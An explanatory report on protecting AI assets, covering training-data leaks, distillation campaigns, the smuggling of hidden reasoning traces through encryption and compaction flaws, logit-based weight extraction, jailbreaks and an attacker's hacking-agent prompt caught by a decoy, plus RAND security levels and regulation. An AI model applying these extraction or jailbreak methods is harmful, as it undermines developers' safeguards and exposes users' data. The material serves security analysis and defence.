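A rival has little reason to steal a copy of the public web, since it can collect one itself or download parts of it ready-made. It has more reason to steal expert-written data, because the company pays for every example. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* found that advertised pay varied widely by field and was highest for civil rights lawyers. Suppose a company commissions 5,000 difficult legal problems with model answers, and each takes two hours at $200 an hour. A thief could copy in seconds a set that cost the company $2 million before anyone checked it.

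The instructions given to contractors can be valuable too, because they show what the company is trying to improve. They explain which mistakes to look for and how to choose between two answers. In 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, another data contractor, had left 85 Google Docs containing thousands of pages about its clients' projects open to anyone with the link. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* notes that they included at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Outsiders could also edit some of the files, which might have let them change the instructions contractors followed.

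The Next Web argues that competitors can replicate a dataset more easily than the methods behind it. That seems right for a rich competitor, which can hire its own lawyers to write examples. A company with less money might gain more from the finished examples. Mercor sells to several competing laboratories, so either company could order similar work from it instead of stealing the data, and some of the same people might do that work. A stolen dataset saves time and money but does not supply the model or the computing power to train one.

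Companies that publish their models' weights may be giving away some of their training data. Barbero and Gu (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, recovered examples from the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions, solve problems and behave safely. They searched for text with the same meaning as the originals as well as exact copies. When they trained a base model, which had not been through those stages, on the recovered examples, it gained a meaningful part of the original model's performance. Their experiments covered only open models, and a hosted model's safeguards would make the same attack harder.

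Nobody has publicly shown that a competitor improved a model with files from Mercor or Scale AI. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because such use would be hard to detect and the company would have reason to hide it. Meta's decision to leave Mercor suggests that a large customer took the risk seriously.

### Safety examples and lists of dangerous documents

A safety training example typically pairs a harmful request with the response the developer wants. An attacker who read the whole set could see which subjects and languages it covers well. If it held thousands of refusals about explosives but only a few about a certain toxin, the attacker would know to try the toxin first. The developer's written rules could also help an attacker, who could learn from them which requests the developer considers acceptable and disguise a forbidden request as one of those.

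This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect. In the experiment on coding agents, attackers did much better once they knew the system prompt. But a model follows its system prompt directly, while training examples affect its behaviour only through the weights. A model may refuse requests about a toxin that appeared in few training examples because it has learned a more general rule.

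Attackers can also look for weak spots without the examples. Best-of-N found a working jailbreak for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without inside information, in 258 random attempts on one book. Someone with the weights needs the examples even less, since retraining can remove the refusals altogether. Leaked examples would probably be most useful against a separate filter, because an attacker could use them to train an imitation of the filter and practise attacks on it.

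Leaks of safety material have mostly caused embarrassment. In 2025, the magazine Inc. found safety guidelines from Surge AI, a contractor whose workers help train models such as Claude. Futurism reports that the guidelines covered medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content. The same year, Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's rules on acceptable chatbot behaviour, which allowed false medical information and "sensual" chats with children. These rules were a greater danger to the public than their disclosure. Willison (2025) called their contents grim but thought such documents were among the best descriptions of how these systems should behave, and wanted companies to publish more of them.

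A list of the documents a developer has removed from its training data, such as hazardous biology papers, could be more dangerous. Many of those papers are public, but they are scattered among millions of harmless ones. With a list chosen by experts, an attacker would know what to read and which documents to train the model on to restore the missing knowledge. A list from a crude automatic filter would be less useful because it would include many harmless documents. There seems to be no public case of such a list leaking, and no experiment on how much one would help an attacker.

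Developers can reduce this risk with little effort. They often don't need to keep the list, because they can run the filter again. If they need a record, they can replace each document with a fingerprint, a short code computed from its text. They should compute the fingerprints with a secret key and store that key separately, because otherwise anyone with a copy of the same web pages could compute the same fingerprints and look for matches.

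## Copying a model without its weights: distillation, hidden reasoning and training methods

A company can train its own model on the answers of a rival's finished model, a technique called distillation, instead of stealing expert-written examples from a contractor. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of building their AI models this way. Nobody in these cases took the weights, and most of the requests looked like ordinary use of a product.

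### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a teacher model writes answers and a student model trains on them. LawAI explains that the student traditionally learned from the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs. The term now also covers training on the text of the teacher's answers, which is usually all that a customer of a commercial model can see.

The student's developer sends the teacher a prompt *x* and stores the answer *y*. Training then adjusts the student's weights to maximise the sum of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over all the stored pairs, where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives to *y* after *x*. Because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens, its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The student therefore learns a little from every token, and more from a long answer than from a short one.

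This objective pushes the student towards the teacher's own probabilities, even though the student never sees them. Suppose that at some point in an answer the teacher writes "because" 80% of the time and "although" the other 20%. A student that gives "because" a probability of *q* gets an average score of 0.8 log *q* + 0.2 log(1 − *q*), which is highest when *q* is 0.8. The student needs many samples to learn this, since ten answers might contain "because" nine times and "although" once. Someone with access to the teacher's probabilities could read off the 0.8 directly.

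What the student learns depends on the choice of prompts. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask and how often. In an early and cheap case of distillation, Taori and colleagues trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

The teacher can also score several answers that the student writes, and training then makes the student more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. This gives the student's developer the teacher's judgment as well as its text. It can improve the student more than imitation would, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

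### What the student gains, and whether safeguards come along

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. When the model practised on problems by trial and error, it solved 47.0% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition. When it was trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, DeepSeek's own stronger model, it solved 72.6%. For a small model, copying a stronger one can be much more effective than practising alone.

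But the student must already be a capable model, which its developer has to pay for. The student also learns mainly what the prompts cover, so thousands of coding questions will teach it little about chemistry. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models this way, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

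The student mostly doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account bans run on the developer's servers, so distillation doesn't copy them. The student can learn the teacher's refusals only if the training examples include some, and someone collecting answers to programming questions has little reason to keep any. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that distillation can copy a model's core capabilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. Anthropic goes further and calls distilled models "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Both statements are about how distillation works, and neither comes with a test of how often students refuse harmful requests.

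A distiller can copy restrictions when it wants them. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

The teacher's safeguards also limit what a distiller can collect. A thief with the weights can remove the refusals, but a distiller has to get every answer past the filters. If the teacher refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, the student can't learn it from the teacher's answers. This protection works less well for computer security. Much of what makes a model good at attacking software also makes it good at writing and repairing it, so a developer can't withhold every answer that would teach those skills without badly damaging the product.

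### Anthropic's account of three campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges (roughly four-fifths) to MiniMax and 150,000 (less than 1%) to DeepSeek.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers, which run large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

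The figures average about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says repetition exposed the campaigns. Hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt, all aimed at one narrow skill.

Anthropic named the companies with "high confidence". It says it traced data attached to the requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running and compared the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check this evidence because Anthropic hasn't published the underlying records, but MiniMax's quick switch is hard to explain as ordinary use.

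Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also said in February that they had been attacked, and that Google cited an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

Buying the answers is cheap compared with training a leading model. Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and a price of $15 per million tokens, the 16 million answers would cost $240,000. A coding agent's longer exchanges would cost more, but probably still a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars that Bengio and colleagues give as the cost of developing a leading model.

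### The September warning about six companies

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named, and alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

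| Company | Exchanges with Claude, from Anthropic's February account | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Copied reasoning, legal and writing skills for its R1 and V3 models from late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Copied programming and mathematics skills from mid-2025; used Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Copied reasoning and programming skills for its M2 model in late 2025 |
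| Alibaba | Not named | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models in late 2025 |
| StepFun | Not named | Copied coding and agent skills for Step 4 in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | Not named | Collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they did not allege that it had ordered them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) makes the same distinction.

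Some details in the advisory don't fit together. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the teacher models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither could have helped train the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions, or combined evidence from different periods. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. These problems are a reason to be careful with the advisory's particulars, but they don't refute its main accusation.

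The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost misleading because it leaves out the data DeepSeek got through distillation. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research. Adding the price of the answers would hardly change the total, since 150,000 of them would cost about $2,250 at the prices assumed above. The more important omission is what other developers had spent on the teacher models that produced those answers.

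China's government rejected the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The Next Web asked all six companies for comment, and none responded.

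The agencies advised American companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altering answers is a poor idea unless the company is very sure that the account belongs to a distiller. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers with no way of knowing it. Such mistakes seem likely, since resellers mix distillers' requests with other people's. Decoy tools in an agent's scaffold carry less risk, because ordinary users have no need to call them.

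### How much of the rivals' progress distillation explains

The agencies describe distillation as the "core" of the six companies' strategy, and Anthropic says the companies' rapid advances depend on it "in significant part". Both infer this mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is good evidence that the companies found the answers useful, but it doesn't show how much worse their models would have been without them.

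The volume of copied text is hard to interpret. Sixteen million answers of 1,000 tokens each would total 16 billion tokens, while developers train leading models on trillions. But a small amount of well-chosen text late in training can have a large effect, as Alpaca and DeepSeek's own comparison show. MiniMax's quick switch to the new Claude model suggests that MiniMax, at least, saw value in fresh answers from the best teacher.

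Nearly every developer uses distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a post from a researcher who helped build the Olmo models at the nonprofit Ai2, calls it an industry-standard technique. Olmo learned from a mix of open and closed models, and Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight ones. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some degree. Since American companies distil too, the practice alone can't explain why some Chinese companies have done much better than other developers with access to the same teacher models.

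The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, and it argues that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are. That could be right, but checking it would require an estimate of how much distillation contributed to these companies' models, and nobody has published one.

The cleanest test of how much a teacher's answers help would be to train the same base model twice, once with them and once without, but only the companies that make the models could do that. Outsiders can instead watch what happens when access to the teacher gets harder. OpenAI says that on 28 July it shut down a large campaign, which it partly attributes to Moonshot. By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only 93 days behind the best proprietary models on 3 December. This is weak evidence that Moonshot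 can manage without OpenAI's answers, because it may have collected enough of them earlier or found another way to get them.

Distillation has probably helped the Chinese companies stay within months of the leaders, especially in programming and tool use, where Anthropic saw most of the traffic. But the public evidence doesn't show that it is the core of their work, and they still had to train strong base models. The US Treasury secretary's claim, reported by ABC News, that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead" holds only if they do nothing else.

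### Why developers hide a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI shows customers the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, but not the full text. Becker (2026), in *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*, says one reason is that raw reasoning makes far better training data than final answers, because it includes the dead ends and corrections.

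Distillation trains the student to predict each token of the teacher's output. If the teacher answers a puzzle with only "4", the student gets one token to learn from, and it may learn to guess. If the student also sees 400 tokens of working, it can learn how to break the puzzle into parts and what to do when an attempt fails. A summary of the working leaves out most of those steps.

In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security tasks, student models trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after some further reinforcement learning (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, since coding and security skills can also help someone attack software.

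Distillers who can't see a model's hidden reasoning may ask the model to invent some. Anthropic describes prompts from DeepSeek that gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the thinking behind it. This reasoning may differ from how Claude reached such answers, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps are sound.

Hiding the reasoning hurts honest customers. O'Shei argues that they pay for those tokens and need them to supervise agents, because the reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If a customer can't see that an agent has misunderstood its instructions, the agent may delete something before anyone stops it. Summaries help only if they include the warning signs. Customers who can't see the full reasoning have to rely on monitoring by the developer, who can still read it, or watch the agent's actions instead.

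### How the hidden reasoning got out in 2026

The encrypted reasoning that passes through the customer's program, as in Codex, is unreadable without OpenAI's key. But the model has to read the decrypted text to use it, so someone may be able to get a model to repeat the reasoning, as with a system prompt.

*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that people exploited this on a large scale in July, by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and getting the model to write it out. OpenAI noticed a little of this activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 such prompts from 4,000 users, an average of only four each. By the time it stopped the campaign on 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

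OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* stresses that the operators did not break the encryption or get into a database. OpenAI banned the accounts and fixed the bug that let people move reasoning between conversations. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson notes that the company published no technical evidence for this and refused to provide any, citing security.

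Researchers found the same kind of weakness at Anthropic and Google. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov et al., 2026) also showed that the weakness could harm people who had nothing to do with distillation. Developers often publish logs of their work with AI agents without realising what the encrypted blocks in them contain. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories and recovered 182 credentials and 367 pieces of personal information. They also found hazardous information in the reasoning of models that then refused the request. Leaked reasoning can therefore give a distiller some of the material that the teacher model normally withholds by refusing.

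The companies had blocked that method by August. That month, researchers at the security firm Xint found another way to extract the raw reasoning of OpenAI's frontier models, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*. The flaw was in compaction, the feature that shortens a long conversation so that the model can continue working on it. OpenAI had stopped other models from reading the reasoning directly, but compaction could still read it and pass it on.

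OpenAI fixed the flaw on 23 October, three days before Xint published its findings, and paid the researchers $6,000. It did not disclose how the fix works. Becker, who works at Xint, says the flaw would have allowed large-scale distillation. Xint demonstrated the flaw on small mathematics and programming puzzles, which proves that the reasoning was exposed but not that anyone had trained a model with it.

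In November, OpenAI reported that its own attacks extracted protected reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time from GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei writes. Even at 0.2%, a million attempts would produce about 2,000 traces if each had the same chance of success. A campaign of that size would be easier to notice than the much smaller one needed at 54.0%, so the low rate is most useful when combined with monitoring. The test also can't include methods that nobody at OpenAI has thought of, such as Xint's before August.

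A company can't take back reasoning traces that someone has already copied. It can fix the service, and its next model will produce new and perhaps better reasoning, but the old traces remain good training data until other available models surpass the one that produced them.

### A layer recovered from output scores

An interface can also leak facts about the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues worked out part of the internal structure of several commercial models from the scores those models gave to possible next tokens.

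Just before a model picks a token, it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden vector, *h*. It multiplies this vector by a matrix *W* to get a score for each token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the hidden vector has 2,000 numbers, all 100,000 scores for a prompt are computed from those 2,000 numbers. The number of entries in *h* is the model's width, which companies often keep secret.

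A tiny model shows how the scores reveal it. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens and the width is two. For a hidden vector (*a*, *b*), let the four scores be *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and 2*a* + *b*. Three prompts might give:

| Hidden vector (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 7 |
| (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

The bottom row of scores is exactly twice the middle row minus the top row. Every further prompt would also produce some combination of the first two rows, so only two rows are independent, however many an observer collects. The number of independent rows is called the rank of the table. For a real model, the researchers collected more score vectors than the width could plausibly be and measured the rank, which revealed the width.

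The services didn't display all the scores. OpenAI showed the probabilities of only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the missing scores by raising different tokens' scores in turn and watching the probabilities change. For less than $20, they recovered the final matrices of OpenAI's Ada and Babbage models, which have widths of 1,024 and 2,048, apart from a change of coordinates that can't be determined from outside. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that its final matrix would cost less than $2,000 to extract.

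OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. OpenAI stopped customers from combining score adjustments with reported probabilities in the way the attack required. The fix took little effort, and few customers lost anything they needed.

The result caused little direct harm, since a single layer can't generate text on its own and a model's width gives a competitor only a modest hint. It mattered because it proved that an ordinary customer could recover exact weights from a commercial service. The attack relied on the simple multiplication at the end of the model and does not extend easily to earlier layers. Distillation is much more useful to a rival because it copies the whole model's behavior without recovering any weights.

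### Weights for one model, methods for many

A rival with the chips, data and skilled engineers to train its own models can gain more from a company's algorithmic insights than from a stolen or distilled model. A criminal gang normally has none of these resources and would prefer weights it can run immediately. A large company or a state with its own AI programme might prefer the insights, which it can also combine with its own discoveries.

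Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that, among language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. If a single insight halved the cost of training, a laboratory planning a $200 million training run could save $100 million or train a much better model for the same money, and it would save again on the next run. The insight would not save money for a group that can't afford training at all.

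The two kinds of secret overlap. The RAND researchers note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations behind it, such as changes to the architecture. Weights reveal less about how the model was trained, including which approaches failed along the way. Hidden reasoning may also reveal methods, since it shows what kind of thinking the training encouraged.

### Why ideas leak, and how they lose their value

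Someone can explain a valuable training idea in one conversation, while a terabyte of weights takes hours to copy over a fast connection. "Reward the model only for answers that a program can check, and let it think as long as it likes first" is about 100 characters long, about a ten-billionth of the size of the weights, so no limit on network traffic would stop it from leaking. An experienced engineer who hears it still has to work out the details, but knows that the approach works and can skip many alternatives. Even hearing that a promising idea failed can save a rival months.

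Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an outsider could get hold of such insights. The experts they consulted thought human methods, such as recruiting an informant, were highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill. Employees may also reveal things by accident in casual conversation or a conference talk. The RAND team mainly recommends compartmentalisation, dividing up the work so that few people know a complete method. This hinders research, because researchers make progress partly by hearing what their colleagues have tried. Strictly protecting weights interferes less with daily work.

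An insight loses its commercial value when rivals publish it, discover it themselves or find something better. The eight-month trend gives a rough estimate of how quickly this happens. An insight that halves the compute needed is equivalent to about eight months of average progress, and one that cuts it by a third is equivalent to a little under five. A rival that never learns the secret could catch up in about that time through other improvements. This estimate assumes that the rival keeps pace with the field and that the old trend has continued. It also ignores any further discoveries the insight's owner might make by using its lead.

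A product can reveal the idea behind it. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning and kept the training method secret, but everyone could see that the approach worked. Four months later, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and a paper describing how it had trained the model to reason. After that, OpenAI's secrecy no longer protected the general method. DeepSeek may not have discovered the method entirely independently, since the US agencies allege that it had also been distilling American models.

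Insights that customers can't observe may stay valuable for longer. A user can see that a model reasons step by step, but can't see how its developer mixed the training data or kept thousands of processors working together without errors. Rivals may not know that there is a better method to look for. Such knowledge is most likely to leak when employees who have it change jobs. Their new employer may benefit from their experience even if they bring no documents and try to keep their old employer's secrets.

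## Comparing the cases and ranking what to protect

Strict protection costs money and slows down the people who work with an AI system, so no company can protect every part as strictly as its most valuable secret. It has to decide which leaks would do the most harm. The table compares nine parts using ordinal ratings, which are judgements. "High" is worse than "medium", but not by any fixed amount, so adding the ratings up would be meaningless.

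| Part | Main harm | Who can use it | Marginal harm | Can the owner undo the damage? | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Misuse without safeguards | Anyone with enough processors | High if no open model is as good, otherwise low | No | High |
| System prompts | Attacks on the product | Anyone | Low to medium | Mostly, by fixing what the prompt exposed | High, because users can extract them |
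| Scaffold and tool code | Attacks on the product | Skilled attackers, rivals | Low to medium, higher for hacking scaffolds | Mostly, by fixing flaws | Medium on servers, high on customers' machines |
| Feature flags | Rivals learn the company's plans | Rivals | Low | No, but plans soon become public | Low |
| Evaluation sets | Misleading test results | Anyone training or testing a model | Medium, high for dangerous answers | Mostly, by writing new questions | Medium |
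| Training data | Loss of privacy, loss of expensive work | Criminals, rivals | Low for web text, high for private records | No | Medium |
| Reasoning traces | Copying of the model's abilities | Companies that train models | Medium | No, but their value fades | Medium |
| Algorithmic insights | Copying of methods | Well-funded companies and states | High for those who can use them | No | Very high |
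| Credentials | Attacks on the product | Anyone | High while they work | The access, yes; copied files, no | Low |

A leak of frontier weights is worse than a leak of feature flags in every respect, so weights deserve more protection whatever the company's circumstances. Weights and algorithmic insights are harder to rank, because which one a company should protect first depends on who is likely to steal from it.

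### Ratings open to dispute

The marginal harm of stolen weights is the most important disputed entry. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a theft by a rival state could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, which suggests the loss would be smaller. A loss of years is plausible only if the developer keeps a much stronger model for its own use, or if the thief can use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

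Knowing the system prompt helped the attackers a lot in the experiment on coding agents, but a leak usually adds less than that experiment suggests, because users can extract most prompts anyway. System prompts therefore get a lower rating than the experiment alone would support.

It's also debatable whether only rich organisations can exploit algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief who lacks the computing power to use an insight can sell it to someone with enough computing power. So even a small criminal group that could never train a model is a threat to a company's methods. A thief can also sell weights that are too large to run on their own machines.

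Evaluation sets get a "medium" because a leaked test could give a misleading result and lead a company to release a dangerous model. Nobody has shown that this has happened, so the rating is based more on reasoning than on recorded harm. The rating for scaffolds has better support because public scaffolds came within a point of Claude Code in one comparison, though nobody has run a similar test with a private scaffold built for hacking.

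### How a stolen key does damage

An API key fits on one line of text and works as soon as someone pastes it into a program. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes how attackers use such access. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy resembling an unprotected AI service. Attackers sent it the complete instructions for a hacking agent, expecting a real model to carry them out.

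The instructions told the model to scan the internet for targets, break into websites, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency-mining software. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without asking for approval. The request came with about 74 tools and a jailbreak, part of which described reading API keys and settings files as ordinary development work. The model could therefore use keys found in each successful break-in to carry out the next.

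The decoy logged more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen API keys, or probes for exposed settings files. These numbers indicate how many people and programs are looking for access, but they don't measure how many get it.

The decoy required no key, but a stolen key to a paid account would also have worked for the attackers. In both cases the owner pays. At $15 per million tokens, a thief who generates a billion tokens over a weekend leaves the owner with a $15,000 bill. The thief also stays anonymous and avoids being banned, because the provider sees the victim's account. This weakens one of the main safeguards of a hosted model, although the provider's filters still apply.

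The owner can end access through a leaked key in minutes by deleting the key's record from the server. The server checks the key in every request against its records, so deleting that record disables every copy. Nobody has to retrain a model or ask customers to install anything.

Noticing the theft usually takes longer than revoking the key. The owner may learn of it only from the monthly bill. Spending limits, alerts for unusual use and keys that expire automatically reduce the damage in the meantime. Companies also need a list of the programs that use each key, or they may hesitate to revoke it for fear of breaking their own product.

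A credential needs as much protection as whatever it gives access to. The key to a test account with a $20 spending limit needs little protection, but an administrator's login that someone could use to copy the weights of an unreleased model needs as much as the weights.

### RAND's levels for weights and for insights

RAND's researchers first drew up their five security levels for weights and later extended them to insights. The table's last column gives examples of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add at each level to protect insights.

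| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget | Examples of added protection for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One person with limited expertise, working for days | $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on important machines |
| SL2 | One capable professional, working for weeks | $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| SL3 | Ten professionals working for months, or an insider | $1 million | Formal compartments; no personal devices for AI research |
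| SL4 | 100 specialists working for a year with a state's help | $10 million | Isolated networks; strict rules on foreign travel |
| SL5 | 1,000 leading specialists working for years with a state's help | $1 billion | No remote work; nobody works in more than one top compartment |

The levels are not guarantees. RAND says a system at SL3 can "likely" stop its class of attacker, but one at SL5 could only "plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the top-priority operations by the most capable states.

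A company can choose different security levels for weights and insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Protecting insights to the same degree as weights would also mean restricting far more of the company's work. Even at the second level, RAND expects a company to keep weights on servers and off laptops, which removes many ways to steal them, but insights are too widely scattered for that.

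RAND leaves each company to decide which insights to protect but lists characteristics that can help. An insight that only a few people need to know is easier to protect than one that hundreds of engineers need. An insight that improves many kinds of model is worth more to a thief than one that improves a single product. The company should also consider whether outsiders can infer the insight from the product or will soon discover it themselves.

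### What the highest level would involve

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies the highest security level to more than weights. The draft, written with help from security staff at several AI companies, also covers the research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model, the inputs an attacker could poison, and the outputs a rival could use for distillation. It is intended mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research.

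The design puts the most dangerous models in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. Researchers work on a larger surrounding network that also has no internet connection. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second, so a thief can't get a large model out quickly even if every alarm fails.

Copying a terabyte of weights at 100 kilobits per second, for example, would take about two and a half years. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, to make room for legitimate work. If the reasoning makes up nine-tenths of the output, the same connection can carry ten times as many answers.

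Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only if the model is much larger than the outputs the company needs. To protect insights and small files such as source code, the company would have to rely on isolating the wider network and vetting its staff.

The isolation also prevents this design from serving the public over the internet. It suits an unreleased model that the company uses internally, but a company that wants to sell the model needs a less isolated copy. Researchers inside the company also could not write and run code interactively within an enclave, because all code there must be tested and digitally signed first. Training one model across several sites might become impractical. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative workaround in which staff carry encrypted drives between sites every day.

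Some of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of their security, and that the usual commercial protections don't cover physical attacks on a chip. They also doubt that private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. They aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, and to let a company switch to it within six months of deciding to.

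A narrower design may be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that only run finished models, with links that physically limit data to one direction. RAND says companies could build them now with proven technology, probably because the buildings don't have to support training or experiments. They would protect algorithms and users' data as well as weights. But their software is fixed and their connections are limited, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

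### What companies promise and what the law requires

Current commitments are mostly well below SL5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan to protect more than its weights by also securing its code and limiting access to its training environments. However, the company promises these measures only "if and when" it finds its models are proficient at certain dangerous tasks. That may be soon enough for stricter passwords, but secure buildings and hardware supply chains take years to put in place. A company that waits for a dangerous test result may have to choose between pausing its work and continuing without enough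 protection.

*California SB 53* (2025) concentrates on weights. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights" against theft and tampering. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security, and it has no matching requirement for system prompts, source code, training data or algorithmic insights.

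The law requires a developer to report unauthorised access to its weights only if the access results in death or injury, though a separate rule covers harm from catastrophes. If an intelligence service copied a model and quietly used it for espionage, the developer would probably not have to tell the state, even though such a theft could be among the most dangerous.

The European Union's code of practice is stricter about theft. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company to report a theft of weights within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been hurt. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules.

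Under the code, companies should keep a register of every copy of their unreleased weights, encrypt the copies, and limit how much data can leave through any program with access to them. At a minimum, companies must plan for insiders and for a team of ten outside professionals with up to €1 million and several months. The outside team is nearly the same as the attacker in RAND's third level.

The code also applies the idea of marginal harm. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This spares companies from guarding a model that adds nothing to what criminals already have. But the rule includes no method for comparing models when one is worse than an open model overall but better at biology. An exemption based on an overall score could leave that model unprotected, even though its ability in biology is what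 most needs protecting.

The code also covers parts other than weights. Companies must secure their networks in general and check training data for tampering. They may not store or analyse what outside evaluators send to a model during tests without the evaluators' permission, which helps keep private test questions secret. They must give their system prompts to the EU's AI Office. The code does not specifically require them to keep algorithmic insights secret.

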